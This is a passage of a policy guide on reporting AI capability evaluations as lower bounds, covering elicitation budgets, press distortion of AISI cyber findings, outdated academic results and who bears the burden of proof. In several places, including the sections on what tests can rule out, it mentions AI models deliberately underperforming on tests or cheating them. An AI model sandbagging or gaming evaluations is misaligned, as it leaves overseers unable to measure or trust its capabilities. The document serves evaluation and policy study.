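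The last sentence matters because a flat curve shows only that the kind of effort the evaluators tried did not raise scores. Dividing the tokens among ten separate runs, and counting a conversation as a pass if any run passed, raised the average HealthBench score from 50% to 78%. The flat result is still the better guide to what a patient would get, but a doctor who can recognise a good reply might benefit more from extra attempts.

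McFadyen and colleagues suggest several reasons why the curve might be flat. The models may have lacked the medical knowledge, which extra thinking wouldn't supply. The language model that graded the replies may have failed to recognise better ones, or the scaffold may not have suited the task. The adviser can therefore say that a bigger budget alone is unlikely to help, but not that the models have reached their limit.

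Flat results are not unusual. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models on a benchmark of general tasks and found that longer runs stopped helping after a point. Giving the models several separate attempts at a task also had limited benefit, because they often couldn't tell which of their answers were correct.

If evaluators mention extra effort only when it raises a score, officials will learn to assume that a model's ability is always much greater than its score. They may then pay for larger tests that reveal nothing new, or take precautions against a capability that the evidence doesn't support. Officials also can't tell whether a score stayed low despite a serious attempt to raise it unless the evaluators tell them.

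### "How much higher could it be?"

Officials who read a statement like this tend to ask how much higher the figure could be. An accurate reply depends on what the evaluators have tested.

If the score was still rising when the test stopped, as with AISI's cyber tasks, the adviser could reply:

> With 20 times more computing, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14. Scores were still rising, so the estimate could go higher, but we don't know how far. AISI could find out more by testing with a larger computing allowance.

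An estimate of the time horizon at a larger budget doesn't belong in the reply yet, because it would be a guess. The time horizon grew sevenfold over a twentyfold increase in budget (about 4.3 doublings), or by a factor of 7^(1/4.3) ≈ 1.6 per doubling. At that rate, another doubling, to 100 million tokens, would give about 22 hours. But this calculation uses only two rough figures and assumes that the pattern continues. AISI is working on methods for predicting the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones, but it lists whether this can be done as an open question.

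If the score levelled off, as on HealthBench, the reply should say which kind of effort failed to help:

> More computing alone probably wouldn't raise the score much. The researchers gave the models over 600 times more, and the average score barely changed. A different method might still raise it.

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that a model solves no new tasks when given a larger one. Once evaluators can show that a test met this standard, an adviser can give this second reply with more confidence.

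If nobody has run a sensitivity test, the reply should be short:

> We don't know. Nobody has tested this model with more computing power or better tools. The evaluators could run that test if the answer would affect your decision.

EFSA's rule for inconclusive findings is to say that there is no conclusion, briefly explain why, and avoid any wording that hints at one. When it lacked the data to judge whether a mould toxin in feed was dangerous to cattle, horses and several other animals, it simply said so in its model wording. An adviser who writes "we don't know, but it could be substantially higher" has given an estimate after admitting that there isn't one. Offering to run a test gives the official something to act on, and since a run costs about $10, she may well decide that the answer is worth paying for.

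### Common faults and how to repair them

| Fault | How it shows in a draft | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A small-budget score appears as the limit | "Models can complete two-hour tasks" | Name the computing allowance and add the score at a larger one |
| The caveat has no size | "The true figure may be higher" | Say how far the score moved in a sensitivity test, or that nobody has run one |
| The bound ignores luck | "At least 30%", after 3 successes in 10 attempts | "3 of 10 attempts, so we are 95% confident that the rate is at least 9%" |
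| The change is relative | "Seven times more capable" | Give both figures: "roughly 2 hours and roughly 14 hours" |
| The starting budget is missing | "Extra computing added only 0.3 points" | "Raising the allowance from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points" |
| A larger budget looks like progress | "The time horizon has risen from 2 to 14 hours" | Say that both figures are for models available at the same time |
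| A comparison mixes budgets | A new model with 50 million tokens beats an old one with 2.5 million | Compare the models at the same budget |
| The hours belong to the wrong party | "AI can work alone for 14 hours" | "Exercises that take a skilled person roughly 14 hours" |
| The test becomes the real world | "AI can carry out cyberattacks" | "AI can solve computer security exercises", followed by what the exercises leave out |
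| All the caveats point upward | The draft mentions larger budgets but not cheating or the shortage of long tasks | Add the evidence that the figure is too high, and say whether the figure already allows for it |
| A flat result is missing | The report covers only the tests in which scores rose | Report the tests in which they didn't, and what the evaluators tried |
| The finding contains advice | "Models scored 67%, so the government should restrict access" | Move the advice to its own section and set out the alternatives |
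| The statement has no date | "Current models" | Give the month of the test and say what would prompt a new one |

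## What happens to the qualification when others repeat it

An adviser controls the wording of her own note, but not of the articles, letters and speeches that draw on it. AISI's work on cyber capability is a good test of whether people keep a qualification when they repeat a claim, because the institute qualified its claim carefully and many people repeated it.

### A claim with three qualifications

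In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explained the 4.7-month doubling time, mentioned earlier, for the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can complete. The estimate came with three main qualifications:

- **A token limit.** Models had only 2.5 million tokens per task, which understates what they can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.
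- **A narrow set of tasks.** The exercises cover only some of the skills needed for a real attack.
- **Doubt about the trend.** Two newer models had beaten the 4.7-month trend, but AISI couldn't tell whether a faster one had begun.

The token limit makes the models look weaker, and it probably makes progress look slower too, since recent models gain the most from extra tokens. The narrow tasks could make the models look more dangerous than they are. If a reporter drops both qualifications, these errors don't cancel out, because the token limit affects scores on the exercises, while the narrow tasks affect what those scores suggest about real attacks.

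Help Net Security covered the post, as did ITPro in *AI is getting better at security*, The Decoder in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* and the broadcaster ARY News in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

| Report | Token limit | Narrow tasks | Doubt about the trend | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
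| Help Net Security | Kept, in the same sentence as the number | Kept briefly | Kept | A trend fitted to past results became "projections" |
| ITPro | Kept, much further down | Kept, much further down | Kept | A repeated doubling became a single one |
| The Decoder | Not given with the number | Not given with the number | Kept | One revision became two |
| Shah | Kept | Dropped | Kept | The length of tasks became the speed of completing them |

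All four articles repeated AISI's doubt about the trend, which was near the top of its post. Whether an article mentioned the token limit depended more on which sentence the reporter copied. AISI gave the 4.7-month figure twice, first without the limit and later with it. ITPro quoted the first version and Help Net Security quoted the second.

Most of the errors occurred when reporters used their own words. ITPro's opening said that newer models had doubled the length of task they could complete "in just 4.7 months". That figure was the doubling time AISI measured over about 14 months, which implies three doublings, or an eightfold increase. Shah wrote that the models had high success rates on short tasks, but AISI was describing its longest ones. That reverses AISI's point, which was that it can't find the models' limit because they succeed on its longest tasks.

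Help Net Security also credited METR with an estimate that software capability doubles every 4.2 months. AISI had calculated that figure from METR's results, so an official who counts it as a second organisation's conclusion gives it slightly too much weight.

Summaries of summaries can introduce further errors. In *Claude Mythos Clears All UK Cyberattack Simulators, Doubling Speed Revised*, gentic news claimed that Claude Mythos Preview's success forced AISI to cut its doubling-time estimate from 8 months to 4.7. AISI had made that revision in February, before it reported any results for the model.

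### The ministers' version

A month before AISI's post, two British ministers gave business leaders a simpler figure in an open letter, *AI cyber threats*. Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that, by AISI's assessment, "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every 8 months previously. The sentence before was about cyber capabilities, but they gave no task type, token limit, success rate or period. AISI had not yet published its February estimate, so readers couldn't look up the conditions there.

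Kendall and Jarvis didn't explain why they wrote 4 months. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months rounds to 5, and leaving out any one model still gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI may have given the ministers a newer estimate that included Mythos Preview. Over a year, doubling every 4 months gives an eightfold increase, compared with about sixfold for every 4.7 months and slightly less than threefold for every 8 months.

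Computer Weekly then repeated the ministers' figure without conditions, and techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* attributed it to "AISI's latest report". IoT Insider wrote that "AI capability is doubling roughly every four months", which a reader could take to include translation or medicine as well as hacking. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quoted an adviser at the security company Huntress who restored the words "cyber offence" but called the letter "an alarm bell".

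The lost conditions probably did little harm to the letter's main advice. The ministers asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, get a basic security certificate and sign up for official warnings. These steps are sensible whether capability doubles in 4 months or 8. The conditions would matter more to a company that used the figure to decide how quickly to replace its old systems.

### Old results in academic papers

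The press sometimes made AISI's result sound stronger, but academic papers can lead officials to underestimate current AI. *Frontier Lag*, which Gringras and Salahshoor posted in May 2026 and revised in September, examined this problem in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Their database search found 112,303 candidate papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. A language model then screened the titles and abstracts and selected 18,574 papers that had tested named language models on practical tasks, including some outside the five fields. It also read the full text of 4,766 papers, and the two researchers coded a sample by hand to check its results.

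To measure how old the results were, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and on which GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the best model in the paper from the score of the best model available to the public at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points, which is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

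The size of that gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Most papers didn't say, so the researchers assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year reduces the median gap to 3.8 points, while assuming no delay raises it to 14.8. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median was 3.5 points. Those papers may be more careful than average, but the typical gap could still be much smaller than the headline figure. Under all of these assumptions, the models tested in papers lag behind the best models.

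The full texts often left out how the researchers had tested the model:

| Detail | Share of papers that gave it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off, for models with that setting | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

Abstracts, which are all that many busy readers see, gave the reasoning setting in only 2.2% of cases.

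Some papers didn't identify the model properly. Of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the audit counted 810 that tested nothing better than GPT-3.5. Only 174 of these named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3, and most of the rest just wrote "ChatGPT", which the audit treated as GPT-3.5. Papers in leading medical journals identify the model more reliably. In a study of 159 such papers by Ko and colleagues, which the audit cites, 96.9% gave the model version, but only about half gave the exact prompt, and 6.3% said whether the model had web access.

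In about 52.5% of the abstracts, the conclusions were about AI in general rather than the models tested. Suppose a team gives a small 2024 model legal questions, with a plain prompt and no tools, and it answers 55% correctly. If the score passes the usual checks, it is roughly a lower bound on what that model can do. The paper comes out in 2026 with an abstract saying that "language models struggle with legal reasoning", and an official concludes that current AI can't do much better than 55%. She has treated a lower bound for one old model as an upper limit for all the new ones. A current model with good tools might score 90% or still score 55%, and she can't tell which from the paper.

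The audit doesn't show how often such conclusions are wrong, because the researchers didn't rerun any tests on newer models. They had expected papers with negative conclusions to use more outdated models than papers with positive ones, but found no significant difference. An official therefore shouldn't dismiss a paper just because it reports a failure. She should check the model, the date and the settings, and if the answer matters to her decision, ask someone to run the same questions on a current model.

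### Figures that go out of date

Even a correctly quoted result can become outdated. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview couldn't complete "Cooling Tower", and a month later it reported that a newer version had. The newer version had the same name, so the statement "Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower" was no longer true.

AISI then built a much harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) announced that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, had succeeded in every completed run. The older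 GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

An official who still quoted the May results in December would have been right about Mythos Preview but badly wrong about the best models. If a named version genuinely succeeded at a task, that stays true, but statements about what AI can't do, or about "the best models", can become outdated within weeks.

Better methods can also make a figure obsolete without a new model. AISI's estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14 when it used a larger token budget. Occasionally the new figure is lower, as with METR's correction in March 2026.

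### Keeping the qualification attached

The simplest remedy is to put the most important condition in the same sentence as the number. The May coverage supports this, since Help Net Security copied the token limit along with the figure, as does The Decoder's report on METR's "at least 16 hours", which gave the confidence interval in the same sentence. This evidence comes from a few articles rather than a controlled experiment, and some reporters join a condition to the result even when the source states them separately. AISI mentioned the disabled safeguards in a separate sentence from the Zero Energy results, but Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, put "in all 12 runs, with safeguards off" in her summary line.

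Her headline left out both the safeguards and the typical time. Five hours was the time for the fastest run, and Engadget gives the median as about 15 hours. An evaluator who doesn't want the fastest run in the headline should put the median first.

A sentence can hold only so many conditions. In its May post, AISI included an example with all of them: the test set-up, the token limit, the model, the success rate, the length of the tasks and their similarity to AISI's own. It was 42 words long and about an older model, and Help Net Security, ITPro and Shah all left it out. A summary for reporters to quote should be shorter and carry the main finding. AISI could have offered this one:

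> Between late 2024 and February 2026, the length of the cyber exercises that leading AI models could reliably solve within a fixed computing limit doubled about every five months.

Reporters use such qualifications when they are given them. Help Net Security and ITPro both quoted AISI's general warning about benchmark results. When AISI wrote in December that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared in this blog", Engadget quoted this and explained that the results showed minimum capabilities rather than upper limits.

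That "minimum" also needed a condition. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error had given the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login details. The result is therefore a lower bound on what the models can do from inside a network, not on whether they could get in. Mathur kept this caveat but called Zero Energy "weakly defended", which was how AISI described the earlier, easier test.

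Dating a figure means giving the exact model version and the month of the test, since the publication date can be much later. Engadget reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, which they can do only if the analysis has a date. For academic papers, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist. Reporting its three core items, which are the exact model version, the scope of the claim and whether reasoning was on, would take about two sentences. Nobody has yet shown that the checklist improves reporting. The researchers plan to repeat the audit in 2028 but acknowledge that it won't show whether the checklist caused any change.

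Evaluators should also publish both upward and downward revisions, for the same reason that they should report flat results. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy's ranking of AI models by hacking ability, is a useful example of the format. The updated edition leaves the original findings unchanged and adds new results, with a notice on the cover that these replace the old rankings where noted, so readers can see what the company first claimed and what it now believes.

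A revision helps only if it reaches the people who used the old number. Kendall and Jarvis's letter was updated on 22 April, about three weeks before AISI published its conditions. An evaluator who knows that a minister has quoted one of her figures should send the correction to the minister's office as well as posting it online.

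## Whether a lower bound shifts the burden of proof

An official who knows that a score is a lower bound still has to decide what to do about any capability the test may have missed. Suppose a model fails a test of whether it can help someone make a chemical weapon. The developer says nobody has shown the model to be dangerous, and a critic replies that nobody has shown it to be safe either. Both are right, so the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof.

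### Who produces evidence and who loses without it

The burden of proof combines a duty to produce evidence with a default rule about who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, an economic analysis of court procedure, explains that the two usually work together, so a plaintiff who has the burden loses if nobody introduces any evidence.

A law can set rules for presenting evidence without saying which side prevails if the evidence is inconclusive. *Schaffer v. Weast*, a 2005 US Supreme Court case, concerned the schooling of a boy with learning disabilities. Federal law let both sides present evidence and cross-examine witnesses at a hearing. But according to the opinion, which Wrightslaw reproduces, Congress had never explicitly stated which side bore the burden of proof, so the Court had to decide.

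Rules on AI can have the same omission. A law might require a developer to test its model and publish the results, yet allow the release unless a regulator proves that the model is dangerous. The developer then has to produce evidence, but the regulator can't stop the release if that evidence is inconclusive. A law could also do the opposite, by having a government institute run the tests and making the developer delay the release until the institute is satisfied.

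*Declare and Justify* would put both burdens on the developer. Developers would publish the assumptions behind their tests, for example that the evaluators had adequately elicited the model's capabilities, and outside experts would review the reasons for believing them. Development would stop if a test revealed unacceptable danger. It would also stop if the reasons were inadequate, even if no test had found anything wrong.

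### The argument for a shift

The case for putting the burden on developers runs roughly as follows:

1. A failed test doesn't show that a model lacks a dangerous capability.
2. If the model does have the capability, the harm could be severe.
3. The developer is better placed than anyone else to find out.
4. So the developer must show that the model is safe before releasing it.

Akash (2023) argued for this conclusion in *Reframing the burden of proof*, asking companies to prove that their models are safe instead of expecting auditors to prove them dangerous. *Taking control* (2023) similarly argues that company policies built around tests for dangerous capabilities "reverse the burden of proof" by letting developers continue until the risks have already appeared. It proposes prohibiting development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer provides positive evidence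 of safety.

A lower bound supports only the premise that failing a test doesn't prove a model lacks a capability. A score on a crossword benchmark is also a lower bound, but nobody thinks a developer should have to prove that its model can't solve harder crosswords. The reason to require such proof for chemical weapons is that they can kill people, which evaluators don't learn from the score.

The premise about harm supports a cautious default. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Affirmative safety* that such a default is normal in high-risk industries, where developers or manufacturers must show that their activities keep risk below an acceptable level. Designers of nuclear reactors, for instance, must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

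The premise about the developer's position mainly supports a duty to produce evidence. A developer can test versions of the model that have had no safety training and train them further to see what they learn. Outsiders often can't, or can do so only through a restricted service, as METR did with GPT-4. The default also affects how hard a developer will look for capabilities. If it may release any model that fails the tests, it benefits from weak elicitation. If it has to justify the release, it has a reason to run a test that will convince a sceptic, although it would still benefit from one that only looks thorough.

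But the developer doesn't always know most. Governments hold classified information about what hostile states can do, and a developer needs that information to judge how much elicitation is enough. The duty to produce evidence can therefore be shared. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that the company providing a model should supply evidence of the model's capabilities and known limitations, and that the organisation using it should justify that use.

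The lower bound makes officials' default rule for inconclusive evidence more important. Tests often can't settle whether a model is dangerous, so that rule will decide many cases, but the bound doesn't help officials choose which rule to use.

### What tests can rule out

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes the fullest case that capability tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart, who also wrote *Declare and Justify*, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. They treat a completed task as a lower bound, so safety measures must at least guard against what the model has shown it can do. The measures should go further, but nobody can be certain how much further.

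Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't establish an upper bound, both because better elicitation might turn a failure into a success and because models can learn from material in their instructions without further training. A model that narrowly fails each part of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skills while it works, so testing the parts separately could understate its ability to do the whole task.

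They conclude that evaluations can't reasonably be the only trigger for precautions, or the main factor in policy decisions. They recommend several other measures:

- Developers should set conservative "red lines", at levels well below those they would choose if tests were reliable, and stop if a model crosses one until they can make a principled case for safety.
- Independent auditors should have the same access to models as the developer's own staff.
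- Developers should invest much more in security, since a thief could modify a stolen model.

Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that these steps are incremental and that they have no adequate answer for how to make AI safe.

Barnett and Thiergart also make an exception that weakens the claim about upper bounds. To judge whether criminals could misuse a model, evaluators need to consider only what people can get it to do. If evaluators are reliably better at this than criminals, then a failure by the evaluators is good evidence that criminals would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could reach that level in principle, but that current evaluations fall well short. The exception fits Redwood Research's view, mentioned earlier, that a developer may be able to set an upper bound for a small, known group of users but probably not once anyone can download the model.

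Some experts see the asymmetry the other way round. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes Righetti's view that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous.

Both views can be right, because Barnett and Thiergart compare a score with the model's best performance, while Righetti compares a test with real harm. Failing an easy test is reassuring if nobody could do the dangerous task without the skill the test measures, and if the evaluators made a serious effort to elicit that skill. *Declare and Justify* warns that the first condition fails if the dangerous task can be done another way that the evaluators didn't anticipate.

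### How much a failed test should reassure

A model's failure on a test can be strong or weak evidence that it lacks a capability, depending on how often the test misses that capability when it is present. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. Of 1,000 models like it, 300 would have the capability and 700 wouldn't.

If a test misses the capability 40% of the time, 120 of the 300 dangerous models would fail it. All 700 harmless models would also fail, so 120 of the 820 models that failed, or about 15%, would be dangerous. If the test misses the capability only 10% of the time, 30 of the 730 models that failed, or about 4%, would be dangerous.

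If officials restricted a model whenever the chance was above 10%, they would restrict the model after the weaker test and release it after the better one. In both cases they would read that the model had failed and that its score was a lower bound.

In general, if π is the chance before the test and m is the miss rate, the chance after a failed test is

πm / (πm + 1 − π).

With a starting chance of 30%, the result drops below 10% once the miss rate is under about 26%. The starting chance matters just as much:

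| Chance before the test | After failing a test that misses 40% | After failing a test that misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 15% | 4% |
| 80% | 62% | 29% |

If experts already think a model is very likely to have the capability, even the better test can't bring the chance below 10%. The weaker test is enough if they think it very unlikely. Two officials can therefore accept the same test result and disagree about how likely the model is to have the capability, because they began with different expectations.

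The calculation assumes that the test never credits a model with a capability it lacks. Real tests sometimes do, because a model cheats or has seen the answers. If the better test wrongly passed 20% of harmless models, the chance that a model has the capability after failing would rise only from 4% to 5%. A pass would be far less conclusive, because about a third of the models that passed would be harmless.

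A team that repeats a test with the same scaffold will probably miss the same things twice, so a second team with different methods would add more. If two tests each miss 40% of dangerous models and their mistakes are unrelated, only 16% of those models would get past both, and a model that failed both would have about a 6% chance of being dangerous. Both figures would be higher if the tests tended to miss the same models.

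The main difficulty is that evaluators rarely know the miss rate. They could estimate it by training a model to hide a known ability and checking how often the test detects it, or by counting how often later work has revealed capabilities that earlier tests missed. Neither method covers dangers that nobody thought to test for. It also helps to check how much the score rises with more effort, since a steep rise suggests that the first test could easily have missed something.

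### Where the threshold comes from

Officials can't get the 10% threshold from the test. It depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Let H be the cost of releasing a model that turns out to be dangerous, and D the cost of restricting one that turns out to be harmless. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, restricting it has the lower expected cost when pH is greater than (1 − p)D, which means when

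p > D / (D + H).

A 10% threshold therefore implies that a wrong release is nine times as costly as a wrong restriction. Officials who weigh the costs differently will reach different decisions from the same two tests:

| Cost of a wrong release, compared with a wrong restriction | Restrict above | After the weaker test (15%) | After the better test (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | Release | Release |
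| 9 times as high | 10% | Restrict | Release |
| 99 times as high | 1% | Restrict | Restrict |

The formula for the threshold does not include the lower bound. Weak elicitation raises the miss rate, and therefore the chance that a model has the capability despite failing the test, but it doesn't make a chemical attack worse (H) or a delay more expensive (D). Someone who argues that a model needs restricting because its score is only a lower bound is making an unstated assumption about H and D.

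People can reasonably disagree about these costs. A drug regulator who blocks a good medicine causes deaths, while an aviation regulator who demands an unnecessary inspection mostly wastes money. AI could resemble either case, depending on the model. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, argue for precaution about severe harms. They also expect large benefits in areas such as education and medicine, and ask for careful cost-benefit analysis where safety measures would limit those benefits.

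The seriousness of a mistake also depends on whether it can be undone. A company can withdraw a model it offers through its own website, but not one it has published for download. Zhang (2026) emphasises in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that this makes the decision before release more important. An official could therefore reasonably set a lower threshold for a downloadable model than for the same model on a company's servers. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* similarly ties the evidence required to how severe an error would be, who would suffer from it, whether it is reversible and what the alternatives are.

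The formula leaves out a third choice, running a better test first. That is often the best choice when the chance is near the threshold, because either mistake would do far more harm than the extra effort of testing.

### Whether any model could ever be cleared

The most serious objection to shifting the burden is that if developers must show that a capability is absent, and failed tests never show this, no developer could release anything. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) makes a version of this point about general-purpose models. It argues that guaranteeing nobody can use one for harm would be like trying to build a computer that nobody could use to email a blackmail threat.

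In law, a requirement to prove the impossible is called *probatio diabolica*, or "devil's proof", and a common remedy is to move the burden to the other side. So although the premise that tests can't show that a capability is absent seems to support putting the burden on developers, it can also be a reason to take it off them.

Some people who worry about AI risk agree that safety can't currently be proven. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He didn't expect any amount of investment to change this in the foreseeable future. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 being able to help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that ruling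 out the next level of capability might soon be difficult or impossible.

The objection does not apply to weak models. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the trivial example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Anyone who knows its design and training data can conclude without a test that it can't process audio. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that developers can make a strong case for a model whose capabilities fall far short of the dangerous level, because even a much better scaffold wouldn't raise them to that level. But it rates this kind of argument as weak for future models, since the margin shrinks as models improve. The objection is therefore strongest for the most capable models, which are the ones officials most need to decide about.

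#### Limiting the test to what an attacker could do

Developers can narrow what they have to show. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind define the goal of elicitation as finding the score that is likely to be reachable with about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would make. Under that definition, a developer would need to show an upper bound only on the score that a specific kind of attacker could reach, which may be much lower than C, the highest score that anyone could plausibly reach.

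Shah and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear point at which to stop, because there will always be some way to improve a model's performance. Evaluators could put in more effort than any likely attacker, but the researchers think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of resources. They leave open how much effort is right.

Evaluators may not need to outspend attackers, though, if they have advantages attackers lack. Shah and colleagues suggest that Google DeepMind give the people testing its safeguards extra help, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might make. For the same reason, capability evaluators could use a version of the model without safety training. This works only as long as attackers can't get the same version, so it helps little once a developer has published the model.

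The description of the attacker has to be specific. Zhang proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time, and fixing the description before the test, as medical researchers fix their analysis before a trial. Otherwise a developer could choose a weaker attacker after seeing the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company policies, gave one company 75% for matching its elicitation to the resources of likely attackers, but asked for more detail on those resources. An official can ask what resources any test assumes an attacker has.

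This approach covers only misuse by people. *Declare and Justify* points out that if the worry is a model acting harmfully on its own, no human attacker's budget sets a limit. Evaluators would have to elicit nearly everything the model can do, and the model might deliberately underperform. Barnett and Thiergart don't know how anyone could at present justify a claim to have done this, so the objection remains largely unanswered for this risk.

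#### Stating a probable limit

Developers could also offer a probability instead of a guarantee. Suppose a model scores 40% on a set of tasks, and officials have agreed in advance to restrict any model that could reach 75%. The evaluators forecast what the model would score with a hundred times more effort, and are 95% confident that it would stay below 70%. The officials would not restrict the model, although nobody has proved that it can't reach 75%. If the forecast's upper limit were 80% instead of 70%, they would restrict it.

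Evaluators disagree about whether they can make such forecasts well. Optimists expect to find regular relationships between effort and score. A team that had spent $1 million on elicitation could then predict what $10 million or $100 million would add, and widen its forecast to account for its past errors. Sceptics doubt that tests of a model's behaviour can support such predictions, and expect the final numbers to be mostly expert guesswork. The optimists answer that experiments will show who is right. If the experiments find no regular relationship, that would be a reason for more caution with every model.

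So far the evidence favours waiting. AISI still lists predicting large-budget results from small-budget ones as an open question. GPT-4 Turbo's jump on the buffer overflow test with the Naptime scaffold would have fallen outside most forecasts. Even if the forecasters are perfectly calibrated, a 95% limit will be wrong for about one model in twenty, and whether that is acceptable depends again on how harmful each of the two mistakes would be.

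#### Showing that the risk is low enough

Regulators can require developers to show safety without requiring zero risk. Wasil and colleagues propose that regulators set a maximum for each kind of risk and that developers show they are below it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides the work the same way and suggests that developers might then release models in stages, which would make oversight easier.

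The maximum can still be too strict for tests alone to meet. Wasil and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, a maximum of 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons. If a developer had to show that the chance of its model having the capability was that low, starting from an estimate of 30%, its test could miss no more than about one dangerous model in 43,000. No current test has been shown to be nearly that accurate.

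But a capability doesn't necessarily lead to a catastrophe. If a model with the capability had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one, the developer would only need to get the chance that the model has the capability below about 1%, and a test with a miss rate of about 2% would be enough. Safeguards can lower the chance of a catastrophe further. Shah and colleagues distinguish a safety case based on inability, in which the model can't do the dangerous task, from one based on controls such as monitoring and restricted access. A developer that can't show inability may still be able to make a case based on controls. Users can remove most of the controls from a downloadable model, so its developer depends much more on showing inability.

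The objection therefore defeats a rule that requires developers to prove a capability is absent, but not one that requires them to show that the risk from named attackers is below a stated level. Even under this weaker rule, the risk estimates will depend heavily on judgement, and officials will still need a default for cases where the experts disagree.

### Reporting a finding or arguing for a policy

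An evaluator can use "lower bound" to report a result or to argue for a restriction, sometimes in nearly the same words. "The model solved 67% of the tasks, and better tools might raise that" is a finding. "The score is only a lower bound, so we should treat the model as dangerous" is a policy argument, because its conclusion depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. To tell the two apart, an evaluator can ask whether someone who thinks restrictions are very harmful could accept the sentence without changing her mind about them. She could accept the first sentence but not the second.

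*International Agreements on AI Safety* quotes AISI's statement that evaluations can't currently act as a "certification". The statement passes this check because it describes a limit of the method, and both a cautious official and a permissive one can use it. Krueger's remark to Canadian legislators also describes a limit, but legislators who hear only that tests can't show safety may conclude that they should restrict AI, without considering the downsides.

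An evaluator can just as easily slant the decision toward release. If the default is release, "we found no evidence of a dangerous capability" works as an argument for release, even if the test would have missed the capability half the time. Leaving out the test's weakness influences the decision as much as exaggerating the danger does.

The effect of a sentence also depends on the rules the reader applies. "We could not rule out that the model can do this" has no consequence if a regulator must prove danger, but could delay a release if the developer must prove safety. The evaluator should write the same sentence in both cases. If she softens it because a release depends on it, or strengthens it because she thinks the rule is too lax, officials can no longer tell what she found.

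An evaluator who wants to help with the decision can do more by describing how good her test was than by arguing for a policy:

> The model failed every task in our test of this skill. We used tools and computing that a skilled team of five could afford. In our judgement, a test like this would miss the skill about one time in four. We did not test what a state agency could do.

An official who began by thinking there was a 30% chance that the model had the skill would now put it at about 9.7%, just under her 10% threshold for restricting the model. That figure assumes the test would miss the skill one time in four. If the evaluators had judged that it would miss one time in three, the figure would be 12.5%, and she would restrict the model. Nobody can judge the miss rate accurately enough to tell a quarter from a third, so she shouldn't base her decision on that difference. She would do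 better to ask a second team to test the model with different methods.

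## Who must prove what under current company policies and laws

Several company policies and laws already determine who loses when a test is inconclusive, even if they never mention a burden of proof. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are the companies' own rules for dangerous capabilities. The EU's AI Act is binding law, and a Code of Practice published a year later gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply.

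| Rule | Who produces the evidence | Standard | If the evidence is inconclusive | Is weak elicitation a reason for caution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | The judgement of its leadership, advised by an internal safety group | In practice, OpenAI has added safeguards when scores were high | Only if a model may be underperforming on purpose |
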